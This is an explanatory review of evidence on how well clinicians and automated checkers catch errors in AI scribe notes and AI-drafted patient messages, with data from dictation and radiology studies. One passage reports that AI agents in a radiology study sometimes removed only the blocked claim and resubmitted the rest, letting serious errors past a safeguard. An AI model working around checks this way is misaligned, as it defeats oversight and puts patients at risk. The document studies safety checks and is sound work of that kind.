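Direct measurements of review time are rare. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on scribes, gives an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft in simulated visits, or 72 minutes for a day of 16 visits. At the Swedish median of 93 seconds, the same number of drafts would take 25 minutes, which seems to suggest that real clinicians review about three times as fast as those in simulations.

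However, the 4.5 minutes is a mean, and the Swedish mean was 226 seconds, or almost four minutes, because a minority of very long edits raised it. Some of those were probably drafts that sat open, since the Swedish log measured the time between the first and last change, including any break for lunch or another patient. The log also did not record any reading before the first change or after the last one. A clinician who studied a draft for three minutes and then signed it unchanged would have an editing time of zero. Ninety-three seconds is therefore a fair description of typical editing time, but not a reliable measure of how long a typical review takes.

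Sanmark and colleagues estimate that clinicians spent 55% less time editing notes of telephone visits than notes of in-person visits, possibly because telephone notes are shorter. But Fox's audit found telephone notes describing physical examinations that had never taken place, and a clinician who edits quickly could easily leave such a section in.

A hospital may be able to have both safe notes and a useful scribe. Physicians in the randomised trial reported lower workload and less burnout with either product, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. If the benefit is real and comes from not having to compose notes late in the day, clinicians could use all the time they save to check the drafts and still be better off, but they would have no extra time to see more patients.

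### Replies to patients

The time problem is worse for messages because they are short. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at NYU analysed more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. Use of the drafts rose from 12% to about 20% over the period. Clinicians who started from a draft replied about 20 seconds (7%) faster.

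But the software displayed a draft whether the clinician wanted one or not. The researchers estimated that reading the message and the draft took 135% longer than reading the message alone. Suppose a message takes 30 seconds to read, so its draft takes about 40 more, and clinicians use one draft in five. For every five messages, the draft they use saves 20 seconds, but reading and rejecting even one of the other four takes about 40. The researchers could not tell how often clinicians read the drafts they rejected, so the drafts could save time overall or add to it.

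A Dartmouth team compared AI replies with what clinicians wrote, using 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate details and lacked follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

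Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says that physicians may spend longer editing such drafts than writing their own replies. However, the team measured how much text physicians would have to change and left timing the edits to future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guessed that a draft would help substantially only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of it. This is consistent with the results for the Indian ophthalmologists, who saved time only on the drafts they didn't edit. If editing uses up the time saved, a busy clinician also has a reason to accept a mediocre draft.

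### What clinicians notice and report

Many AI scribes let clinicians comment on a note within the app. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), Dai, Huang and colleagues studied such comments at the University of California, San Francisco, where 470 physicians had used one scribe in 50,123 visits. They found 467 written comments, fewer than one per hundred visits. Only 55 physicians had written any, and one had written 151.

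Dai and colleagues removed groups of comments that did not concern safety, which left 390. Medication problems were the largest group, at 18.5%, and included misspelt drug names, wrong doses and missing instructions for changing a dose. Another 9.5% concerned statements that the software had assigned to the wrong person, or confusion about who was in the room. Problems specific to sleep medicine made up 17.2%, apparently because a single sleep specialist commented a great deal, so the percentages reflect who commented as well as what went wrong.

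A hospital that used these comments to count errors would badly underestimate the total. If drafts in San Francisco had potentially serious errors as often as the Davis physicians reported, more than 2,600 of the 50,123 visits would have produced one. The two hospitals may have used different products, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Dai and colleagues point out that physicians may correct an error without reporting it. Physicians also can't report the errors they miss, and those are the ones that end up in the record. Comments are still useful for finding new types of error, since a single report of a wrong dose is enough to start an investigation.

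In the Australian trial, 43 of 100 clinicians responded to the survey, and 47% of them said they had seen fabrications, including invented drug allergies and blood pressure readings. A fifth of those who had seen fabrications, about four people, said they happened frequently. But 88% of all respondents thought the scribe produced good notes.

The 47% may be surprisingly low. The median clinician in the trial used the scribe for two consultations a week over 16 weeks, or about 32 notes. If 11.5% of drafts contained a fabrication, as the Davis physicians reported, and fabrications were randomly distributed, 98% of clinicians with 32 notes would have received at least one. The Australian scribe may have been more accurate, and some respondents may have forgotten minor fabrications or used the product very little. Many of those who reported no fabrications may also have signed notes containing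 them without noticing.

Questions about frequency have the same weakness. In the randomised trial, physicians said on a five-point scale that they encountered clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" with both products. A physician could give that answer because errors were rare or because they noticed only a few of many.

Clinicians are not very good at judging time either. In Hawaii, the share of clinicians who said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 32% to 8%. In the record system's log, after-hours work among frequent users fell by 3.6 minutes a day, a change that could be due to chance. The survey covered all 79 clinicians and the log figure covered only the frequent users, but Harvey and colleagues also think clinicians may have misjudged the saving. Perhaps the work felt shorter because it was easier. A clinician who believes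 a scribe saves her hours may be reluctant to conclude that she needs to check its drafts more slowly.

One of the Australian doctors told the interviewers that "busy doctors don't check things" and worried that people would stop checking once they were used to the software. Another found a long passage in a draft and could not remember whether the events it described had happened. The doctor said that checking it could take as long as writing the note, and that without a clear memory of the consultation there was little to do but trust the text.

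## Comparisons with and without a human check

Measuring how many errors a check keeps out of the record requires comparing text that went through the check with text that did not. Logs and surveys cannot show this. No published study appears to have made the comparison for a specialist check of AI scribe notes, although Nuance and Augmedix have sold notes with and without one. Hospitals had removed a similar check before, when doctors stopped sending dictation to transcriptionists and began correcting the speech recognition software's text themselves. Researchers counted the errors under both arrangements, mostly in radiology.

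### 217 dictated notes from recording to signature

The most detailed error count covers the older arrangement, which had two human checks. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 office notes, discharge summaries and operation reports that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two US health-care organisations. Nuance's software turned each recording into text, a transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it.

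The researchers replayed each recording at different speeds to make their own transcript, then compared all three versions with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through something like a billing mistake.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
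|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor's signature | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors removed about half of the remaining 41. These are net figures, because reviewers also add errors, as when one transcriptionist typed "hom" for "him". The doctors removed only 29% of all the errors the transcriptionists left, significant or not, so they seem to have concentrated on the clinically significant ones.

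These doctors caught half of the errors, compared with one-third in the portal experiment, even though they had only the errors that a trained listener had left in the notes. It probably helped that they had composed the notes themselves, unlike a clinician reading an AI scribe's draft.

The doctors removed some kinds of error more often than others. Counting errors of any severity, they removed 9 of the 15 medication errors that the transcriptionists had left, but only 3 of the 21 errors in diagnoses and none of the 15 in physical examination findings. The numbers are small, and some of the diagnosis errors may have been harmless slips in wording, but these results don't support the idea that doctors reliably notice mistakes in their own diagnoses, which they would be expected to know best.

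Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still had blanks. When a transcriptionist can't make out a word, they leave a row of question marks and underscores for the doctor to fill in. In three of the 16 notes, the missing word was clinically significant. These marks are very easy to see, so the doctors who signed those notes either hadn't read them or hadn't bothered to fill the gaps.

The transcriptionists took an average of 3 hours and 37 minutes to return a note, although half came back within about an hour. The median time from a note's return to the doctor's signature was 23 hours and 25 minutes. This interval, which Zhou and colleagues call "physician review time", includes nights and time spent on other patients and tasks, so it doesn't show how long the doctor spent reading the note.

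The error counts are less exact than they look. Two people marked the errors, and in a sample of notes they both checked, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found. The researchers could also see the transcriptionist's version while making their own transcript, so they may have repeated some of the transcriptionist's mistakes and undercounted them. Because the recording was the standard, the doctors' slips of the tongue did not count as errors.

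### If the doctor had been the only reader

If the transcriptionist had not checked the notes and the doctors had still caught about half of the significant errors, the signed notes would have contained about 240 of these errors instead of 21, or more than one per note on average. To leave only 21, the doctors alone would have had to catch 95.5% of the errors.

The estimate of 240 is probably too high for the 2016 notes. Transcriptionists had already removed most of the nonsense, so the errors that reached the doctors were the harder ones to spot. In one case, the software transcribed "follow up in 3 to 5 days" as "neck veins are evaluated". If many errors were like that, a doctor would catch more than half of them.

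On the other hand, she would have had far more to correct. The software's text averaged 38 errors per note, most of them trivial, compared with two after the transcriptionist had corrected it. Fixing that many errors takes time and attention, and a doctor who has just fixed a dozen wrong prepositions may feel she has checked the note. Some doctors would have given up and typed the note themselves.

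Many of the dangerous errors were also easy to miss when reading. The software turned "the patient disagreed with this recommendation" into "the patient did agree with this recommendation". It replaced Rapamune, a drug that suppresses the immune system, with verapamil, a heart drug, at the same dose of 4 mg. It cut a list of four allergies to one. In another case, "as needed" disappeared from an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

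Current AI scribes make far fewer errors per note, but a larger share of them are probably of this kind. A fluent language model is unlikely to write that a patient was "driving an Academy and hit another car", as the 2016 software did when the patient's car was a Camry. The doctor therefore has less to correct and fewer signs that something is wrong. The ratio of 240 to 21 doesn't apply to today's notes, and these data don't show whether the current ratio would be larger or smaller.

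### Radiologists who correct their own reports

Many radiology departments removed the transcriptionist. The comparison that comes closest to isolating that change is a conference abstract, *Voice Recognition vs Transcriptionist for Radiology Reporting and Progress in Report Quality* (Momenin, Abdollahi Mofakham and colleagues, 2012), which sampled 100 chest X-ray reports from each of four periods. In the first period, transcriptionists typed the reports from dictation. In the second, software wrote the text and transcriptionists corrected it. In the last two, three months and two years after the department introduced the software, radiologists corrected its text themselves.

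The error rate was slightly lower with software and a transcriptionist than with a transcriptionist alone. When the transcriptionist left, the rate rose to 2.5 times its previous level. The software therefore did not increase errors as long as someone else corrected its output. The error rate was 1.5 times as high in the two-year sample as in the three-month sample, although one might have expected practice to lower it.

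Only two of the 100 reports from the third period and one of the 100 from the fourth had a major error, and most of the other errors just made the reports read strangely. The abstract doesn't give the number of major errors from when transcriptionists were still correcting the text, so it can't show whether major errors increased. The sample also came from only five radiologists, and other things in the department may have changed between the periods.

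Other studies compared transcriptionist-typed reports with reports that radiologists dictated to software and edited. *Error rates in breast imaging reports* (Basma, Lord and Jacks, 2011) found many more major errors with the software, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports* gives the detailed figures. *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015) used 300 reports of each kind from a South African teaching hospital where radiologists could choose either method. *Voice recognition versus transcriptionist* (Strahan and Schneider-Kolsky, 2010) looked for typing errors in two radiologists' MRI reports. AuntMinnie's *Study speech recognition boosts error rates in radiology reports* describes the largest comparison, with 1,887 reports.

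| Source of the figures | Errors counted | Reports with an error: transcriptionist | Reports with an error: software and self-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuntMinnieEurope | Major | 4% | 23% |
| du Toit and colleagues | Clinically significant | 2.3% | 9.6% |
| Strahan and Schneider-Kolsky | Typographical | 14% | 72% |
| AuntMinnie | Any text error | 2.1% | 4.8% |

All four comparisons favour the transcriptionist, by a factor of two to six, but they differ greatly in how serious the errors were. In the largest study, none of the errors would have changed a patient's treatment, though 37 reports contained phrases nobody could interpret, such as "the liver is empty-handed dense".

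Basma and colleagues called an error major if it affected a reader's understanding of the report. Of the 85 major errors in their software reports, 11 concerned punctuation, but two added or dropped the word "no" and two gave a measurement in the wrong unit. A radiologist who reads quickly could miss any of these last four errors, and the next doctor would have no reason to doubt them.

These studies also changed two things at once. Software replaced the typist who worked from a tape, and the radiologist became the only person to read the report, which two people had read before. Some of the extra errors may be due to poor speech recognition rather than the missing reader, and of these comparisons, only the abstract by Momenin and colleagues separates the two causes. The radiologists in the South African hospital also chose which reports to dictate to the software, so the two sets of reports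 may have differed in difficulty.

One radiology practice disagrees with all of this. In Health Imaging's *Speech recognition demonstrates fewer errors than transcribed reports*, its representative says that software was at least as accurate as transcription. He or she cites a hospital's evaluation of 514 reports, which found an error rate of 9.7% for both. The practice had just paid for a new system, so it was not neutral, but the hospital did its own count. The quality of the transcriptionists also matters. In the study of 217 notes, the error rate after transcription was 0.3 per 100 words at one organisation and 0.7 at the other, although the software had done slightly better at the second.

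The radiologists did not become much better editors with time. When du Toit and colleagues returned to their hospital after four years, 24.3% of the software reports contained an error, down from 25.6% at the start. Clinically significant errors had fallen from 9.6% to 6%, but this could be due to chance. The radiologists had all trained in proofreading before they started, and trainees and senior doctors made errors at about the same rate. Together with the rise in errors in the chest X-ray reports, this suggests that a department shouldn't count on experience to make up for the lack of a second reader.

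Radiologists also tend to underestimate how often they are wrong, which gives them little reason to slow down. According to du Toit and colleagues, most radiologists in an earlier study by Quint put their own error rate below 10%, while the department's actual rate was 22%.

Counts of transcription errors may understate the transcriptionist's contribution. In *Speech Recognition Technology Shows Promise for Better Radiology Reports*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), one contributor remembers transcriptionists who noticed errors and omissions in a dictated report, including some of the radiologist's own, and sent it back before release. A study that treats the recording as correct can't measure the benefit of catching the radiologist's mistakes.

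### Why departments removed the transcriptionist anyway

The main gain from software was speed. Strahan and Schneider-Kolsky found that transcribed MRI reports took an average of 89 hours to reach final approval for one radiologist and 39 hours for the other, while approval with software was immediate. Error counts leave out this delay, though a report with a typing error that arrives today may well be safer than a perfect one that arrives in four days.

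In *Voice recognition software versus a traditional transcription service for physician charting* (Zick and Olsen, 2001), two emergency physicians dictated 47 charts using both methods. The software produced a chart in less than four minutes, and the transcription service took 40. Accuracy was 98.5% for the software and 99.7% for the service, so a 500-word note would contain seven or eight wrong words with the software and one or two with the service. Zick and Olsen, who received the software free from its maker, nevertheless called the two nearly equal in accuracy. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* likewise describes human transcription as only "slightly" more accurate, based on similar percentages.

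The savings in money are less certain. According to AuntMinnie's *Voice recognition provides speed cost benefit advantages*, one system cost $789,599 to set up and replaced a transcription service that cost $475,059 a year, so it paid for itself in 20 months. That comparison leaves out the cost of the radiologist's time. In weekend sessions, one of Strahan and Schneider-Kolsky's radiologists completed 13.3 MRI reports an hour with a transcriptionist and 8.6 with the software, so each report took about two and a half minutes longer with the software. Du Toit and colleagues cite earlier research in which total costs rose once the researchers included editing time.

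Few departments seem likely to bring back the second reader. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Voice recognition*, a speaker named Dugar agrees that finding mistakes takes "fresh eyes" but considers having medical secretaries proofread every report unrealistic because it would cost too much. According to the article, it could also delay reports by up to two days.

Basma and colleagues mention a suggestion that radiologists review reports six to 24 hours after dictating them, because people overlook errors in text they have just produced. A clinician who reviewed an AI scribe's note the next morning might notice odd phrases more easily, but she would also remember less of the visit.

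### AI scribes and the people they replaced

The closest comparison for AI scribes involves people who write notes rather than check them. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in which Morey and colleagues compared the AI scribe Abridge with human scribes in 710 emergency visits. Note quality with the AI was similar for adults and lower for children. Physicians using the AI typed significantly more of the note themselves and spent more time in the notes section of the record.

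Human scribes write notes rather than check drafts, so this comparison provides little evidence about what a specialist check would catch. It does suggest that physicians took on some of the scribes' work, as they did in radiology. If physicians had to add text to bring the notes for adults to the same quality, comparing finished notes would not show the difference between the drafts.

The dictation results allow a rough estimate of how much a specialist would help today. Physicians in the Davis pilot reported a potentially serious error in 5.3% of drafts, or 53 in every 1,000. Suppose that each of these drafts has one such error, that a specialist removes 91% of the errors, and that the clinician removes half of those in the drafts she receives. Of the 1,000 signed notes, about 27 would still contain an error if only the clinician checked them, compared with two or three if a specialist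 checked them first.

The specialist would therefore prevent about 24 serious errors per 1,000 notes, compared with about one per note in the dictation counterfactual. Her review prevents fewer errors when the drafts are better, but takes just as long. If she has to replay a 15-minute recording for each note, she spends 250 hours on the 1,000 notes, or about ten hours for each serious error she prevents. A hospital might find that too expensive for routine visits but worth paying for in complicated ones, where serious errors are presumably more common.

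A catch rate of 91% is probably too optimistic for AI scribe notes, because the checker has to judge which parts of a conversation belonged in the note, and even doctors disagree about that. Someone checking dictation compares the text with the words the doctor wanted in it. A vendor that sells notes with and without a specialist's check could measure the real rate by sending a random half of its drafts to a specialist and having outsiders audit all the signed notes against the recordings.

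### Text that no clinician has approved

Removing the signing review instead would have done far less damage, leaving 41 significant errors in the dictated notes rather than 21. This reflects the order of the two checks as much as the reviewers' skill, since the doctors saw the notes only after the transcriptionists had corrected them. Where the signing review is the only check, as with most AI scribes, removing it would leave every error in the draft.

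Zhou and colleagues mention that other users of the record could see a dictated note before the doctor had signed it. Some notes stayed unsigned for weeks or months, the longest for 146 days. Of the notes visible before signature, 14.7% had a significant error, almost twice the rate after signature. If a hospital makes unsigned AI drafts visible in the same way, and no specialist corrects them first, its staff will read the drafts with all their original errors.

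It is less clear how much the signing review improves an AI draft. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, an experimental system that interviews patients and drafts a note and a message to the patient. A primary care doctor then edits and authorises both. Across all groups, the doctors believed they had a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances, and in at least half of the treatment plans. But independent evaluators who compared the edited and unedited notes found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and the plans. Many of the edits only shortened long notes.

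*Assessment of AI-Generated Pediatric Rehabilitation SOAP-Note Quality* (2025) found that AI-drafted notes scored slightly higher when occupational therapists had edited them. Editing helps more with spelling errors. In *Evaluation and comparison of errors on nursing notes*, it greatly reduced the number of errors in notes from speech recognition software, although 28% of the notes from one program still contained errors afterwards.

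The first result doesn't show that a hospital can safely drop the review, because average quality scores are a poor way to detect rare, serious errors. If 5% of drafts have an error that lowers the score by two points on a five-point scale, and clinicians correct a third of those errors, the average rises by 0.03 points. No study of ordinary size would detect that difference, yet among 7,545 notes, the number in the Davis pilot, about 125 patients would have had a serious error corrected. The first result does suggest that much of doctors' editing has little effect on safety.

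A hospital might consider some texts simple enough to release unread, such as automatic replies to routine questions or reports on chest X-rays that the software classifies as normal. The residual error rate would then be the draft error rate for that type of text, and the hospital would need a large audit to establish it beforehand. If an audit of n texts finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. To show that fewer than one report in 1,000 is seriously wrong, auditors would have to check about 3,000 reports and find no serious errors.

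The auditors would also have to be better at finding errors than the clinicians whose review the hospital wants to drop. If they catch only half of the errors, finding none in 3,000 reports shows that the true rate is below about two in 1,000. The result would hold only for the patients, equipment and software version in the audit.

### Errors that later software reads

An error that survives review can also spread, because the next person to use the record may now rely on software that summarizes the old notes. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested whether a doubtful statement that AI has written into one note appears in a later AI summary.

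The researchers used the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database that predates language models, so all the AI text was generated for the experiment. For each test, a language model rephrased a passage from a real note, then wrote a second version that added a diagnosis found nowhere in the record, described as one the doctors were still considering. Another model read the complete record with one version or the other and summarized the hospital stay. The researchers counted the diagnosis as carried forward if it appeared only in the summary of the record that mentioned it.

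This happened in 24.6% of cases with the main model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, when the added diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first kind of diagnosis and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. When a different model wrote the altered passages, it made shorter additions, and the main model carried fewer of them forward.

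The summaries almost always preserved the uncertainty about the diagnosis, with at most 0.6% presenting it as confirmed. But a possible diagnosis can still lead to tests. A doctor on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses truly unsupported, which is a weakness in the method. Seven of those 14 had reached the summary, and the doctor thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

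The usual measures of summary quality did not detect the problem. They score a whole document, for example by its similarity to what a doctor wrote, so one extra condition listed as "possible" barely affects the score. A hospital that monitored its summaries this way could see steady scores while unsupported diagnoses spread.

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of AI summaries accumulating in the record by adding summaries of earlier notes until they made up as much as half of the text. The final summaries were slightly worse than when the same amount of copied human text or standard filler was added. When summaries made up half the text, accuracy was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied snippets, which is only about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model. Rewording the copied text with AI made no difference, so the harm came from the summaries'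 content rather than their style.

These were fairly small models that the researchers could run on their own computers, and the experiment covered a single round of summarising. In practice, software may summarise the same record many times. If each summary had an independent 20% chance of repeating a false diagnosis, the chance that at least one of five would repeat it is 67%. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since the same wording may produce the error every time or never. But each summary that repeats the diagnosis adds another note containing it to the record that the next model summarises.

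Dictation errors seem to have spread less easily. Zhou and colleagues followed up the three signed notes with clinically significant blanks and found no sign of the gaps in later documents. Three cases are weak evidence, and a later reader can at least see from a blank that something is missing. A false "possible" diagnosis looks like any other entry, and a reviewer who followed the link from a later summary to its source would find a real passage in a signed note.

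## Tests of partial review: automated checkers, risk tiers and sampling

Under selective review, people read only some of the drafts, or only some passages of each. This saves a lot of time, but they cannot correct errors in the text they do not read.

Suppose a health system produces 10,000 notes, of which 500 contain a serious error. An automated checker flags 80% of the notes with an error and 10% of the rest, so people read 1,350 notes. If readers catch 60% of the errors in the notes they read, reviewing every note misses 200 errors. Reviewing only the flagged notes misses 260: 100 in notes the checker didn't flag and 160 in notes that people read.

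Flagged review therefore matches full review only if the flags raise the readers' catch rate to 75%. In general, the catch rate on flagged notes has to reach c/s, where c is the catch rate under full review and s is the share of errors that the checker flags. If s is lower than c, flagged review catches fewer errors than full review even if readers miss nothing in the flagged notes.

A rise to 75% is plausible. About 30% of the flagged notes contain a serious error, compared with 5% of all notes, and people find common errors more easily than rare ones. Readers also have more time. Spending two minutes on each of 10,000 notes takes 333 hours. The same 333 hours would allow almost 15 minutes for each flagged note, enough to replay a typical recording.

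It also matters which errors the checker misses. If readers would have overlooked all 100 of them anyway, the 300 errors they catch under full review are all in the 400 flagged notes, so their catch rate there is 75%. Leaving the other notes unread then doesn't reduce the number of errors caught. But if the checker misses errors that readers would have noticed, selective review lets those errors through.

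### Checking the statements in a draft

An automated checker needs something to compare the draft with, and *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) uses the patient's earlier record. A language model splits the draft into statements that each make one claim, and splits the record into facts in the same way. For each statement, the software retrieves the facts closest to it in meaning and wording. A language model then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts, and gives a reason.

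In one AI-written summary of a hospital stay, the checking system accepted 27 of 30 statements. One rejected statement was that the patient had been put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. Nurses had recorded that the tube was for a procedure. Someone reading only the summary would have had little reason to doubt the explanation, because the patient did have septic shock.

The researchers tested the system on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by AI and some by clinicians. Three clinicians labelled each of the more than 13,000 statements, and their majority vote became the standard, with further review when all three disagreed. Fox and colleagues report that, in the final version of the study, the system's best configuration matched the clinicians' labels for 93.2% of statements in AI-written summaries.

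The clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5% of statements, and the preprint concludes that the system is better at this work than the average clinician. However, the comparison favours the software, because the researchers compared its labels with a majority vote, which evens out individual mistakes, but compared the clinicians with each other. When at least one clinician had labelled a statement as not supported, the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. That share is bound to be low because it excludes the statements everyone accepted. Even so, the majority label is least certain for statements that may be unsupported, which are the ones reviewers need to find.

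A hospital also can't work out from overall agreement what share of errors the checker catches. If 90% of statements are sound, a program that approved everything would agree with clinicians 90% of the time and catch no errors. At 93.2% agreement, the checker and the clinicians would disagree on an average of two statements in a 30-statement summary.

The main argument for such checkers is that they save time. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on their labels, or about two and a half minutes each per statement. At that rate, one person would need more than an hour to check a 30-statement summary. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in health care, describes another system that scored summaries of patient records in 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a physician, and its scores agreed closely with the physicians'. Both studies measured agreement, but neither tested whether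 fewer errors reached the record.

Chung and colleagues warn in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), the dataset behind their test, that the records came from one hospital and were largely intensive-care notes. A checker that relies on the record is also less suitable for a visit note, because the record doesn't yet contain any new symptoms the patient mentions. And if an earlier note lists a "possible" diagnosis that is wrong, the checker will find support for repeating it.

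The transcript is a better reference for visit notes, but it can contain speech recognition errors. If the software drops the "no" from "no chest pain", the draft and the transcript agree and the checker doesn't flag the error.

### Why omissions escape, and what recovers some of them

A checker that goes through a draft statement by statement can't detect omissions. Many vendors and researchers instead ask an AI judge to read the whole transcript and note and report any problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the audit of three scribes, tested whether such judges notice omissions.

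They built 500 pairs of notes, each a complete note and a copy with one error. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in the other 202. They then tested eight versions of an AI judge, which differed in what the judge had to check, how it answered and how many times it was asked.

The judges scored each note separately. When the error was an addition or alteration, they gave the faulty copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions the figure was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The checker that Fox's company, Composo, uses in its product reached 52%. Deleting its prompt's instruction not to treat omissions as errors didn't help. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions roughly doubled the share of faulty notes it flagged, to 25.6%, but it also flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

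Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model has something specific to look for. When a draft names the wrong drug, the model can search the transcript for that name, but when a drug has been left out, the question "is anything missing?" gives it no name to search for.

Their remedy starts from the transcript. One model lists the clinically important facts in it, about 39 per visit, without seeing the note. A second step removes doubtful facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A model then checks whether the note contains each fact. If a critical one is missing, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, the system flags the note and names the fact so the clinician knows what to look for.

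The team also tried averaging the results into one score, but a single missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. On a subset of the notes, the averaged score found 7.6% of those with an omission, while the rule about critical facts found 20.6% at the same false alarm rate.

A cheaper method uses a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check them, with enough room to reason. It costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the separate checks, but it flags a problem only with a low score and doesn't name the missing fact.

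| Checker | Test notes: with an omission flagged / complete notes flagged | Commercial scribes' notes: with a verified omission flagged / with no verified error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Open question about the whole note (best version) | 8.3% / 6.5% | 29.9% / 9.8% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% / 2.7% | 51.7% / 22.4% |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% / 6.2% | 85.1% / 44.2% |

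The right-hand column comes from 261 notes in the earlier audit. The checkers flagged far more of these, partly because real drafts leave out many things at once. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions that the audit's strict panel had not counted. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others.

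These results fall well short of the checker's in the opening example. At its original threshold, the single prompt would flag about 4,600 of the 10,000 notes, so people would have to read almost half. At the new threshold, it would miss two-thirds of the omissions. Even if reviewers then caught every error in the flagged notes, they would catch slightly fewer errors than reviewers who read every note and caught one-third, the rate in the portal experiment.

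The physicians in that experiment missed many omissions, but Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. People don't seem to share the AI judges' particular weakness at catching omissions. If that also holds for visit notes, a hospital that uses an ordinary AI judge to select which notes people read will miss some errors that only people would have caught.

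All the methods did poorly when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a draft might leave a positive finding out of the examination section but mention it in the assessment. The separate checks flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. The separate checks were also poor at finding fabrications, so a hospital using them would need another checker for those.

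### Stopping an error before it reaches the record

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) counted the errors that ended up in a simulated record with and without automated checks, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know. Six AI agents, programs that read documents and make entries by themselves, processed 91 versions of 48 invented cases. In 43 versions, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

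The first safeguard was a set of fixed rules that checked, for example, whether a cited report existed, was current and belonged to the right examination. A language model then reviewed the entries that passed, looking for contradictions, unsupported certainty and omissions. When either safeguard blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry.

Without these safeguards, 19.4% of runs ended with at least one high-severity error. The rules reduced this to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the language model reduced it to 13.2%, about a third lower than with no safeguards. The cases were synthetic, so the study can't show whether patients would benefit.

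The remaining errors often cited a source. In the misleading versions, 58% of the agents' serious false statements cited the misleading document. Using a larger model as the checker, which the researchers tried with two of the agents, didn't reduce errors further.

When both safeguards were active, only 32% of the blocks were justified. The agents could try again, so their success rate didn't fall noticeably, but in a clinic each needless flag takes up someone's time. In 24% of the runs with a justified block, a high-severity error still got through, sometimes because the agent removed only the blocked claim and resubmitted the rest. A hurried clinician could make the same mistake by fixing only the flagged sentence before signing the note. Eminovic and colleagues recommend that people concentrate on the statements that automated safeguards can't verify.

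### Reading the riskiest parts first

A hospital can also divide the text into risk tiers and have clinicians read medications, allergies, diagnoses and the plan first, because errors there are the most likely to change treatment. The audit of three scribes supports part of this list, since errors in allergies and medication were the largest group. But it also found invented physical examinations in notes of telephone visits, which a clinician following the list would reach last. A fixed rule that flags any examination section in a telephone note would find these with less work than human review.

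Having the missing-fact checker cover a wider tier of facts catches more omissions but also flags more complete notes. When Fox and colleagues flagged only notes that lacked a critical fact, they caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission. Counting supporting facts as well raised this to 59.0%, but it also flagged 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes routinely leave out supporting facts.

The tiers also need written criteria. Two AI models that graded the same details without any criteria agreed only slightly more often than chance (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written guide, agreement between two graders reached 0.66. Even then, a physician on the team who reviewed ten of the facts behind the flags initially considered only one critical. The physician raised that to six after seeing more context, and thought all ten were clinically important.

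No published experiment appears to have tested whether clinicians catch more errors when they read high-risk sections first. The dictation study is a reason to doubt that they would, because doctors removed most medication errors but few diagnosis errors. Reading the medication list first also won't reveal a drug that the draft left out. The clinician could instead start from a list of every drug and allergy mentioned in the transcript and look for each one in the note. Starting from the transcript helped the software, but nobody seems to have tried it with clinicians.

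### Random samples

A random sample can show how common errors are. If auditors find no serious errors in a sample of 300 notes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all notes contain one, by the 3/n rule. This assumes they missed no serious errors in the sample.

Most hospitals are unlikely to get such a clean result. If the Davis physicians' figure of 5.3% is typical, a sample of 300 drafts would contain about 16 with a serious error, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 3.3% to 8.5%. A sample of that size is large enough to rule out a rate below 1%, but too small to detect a modest change after a software update.

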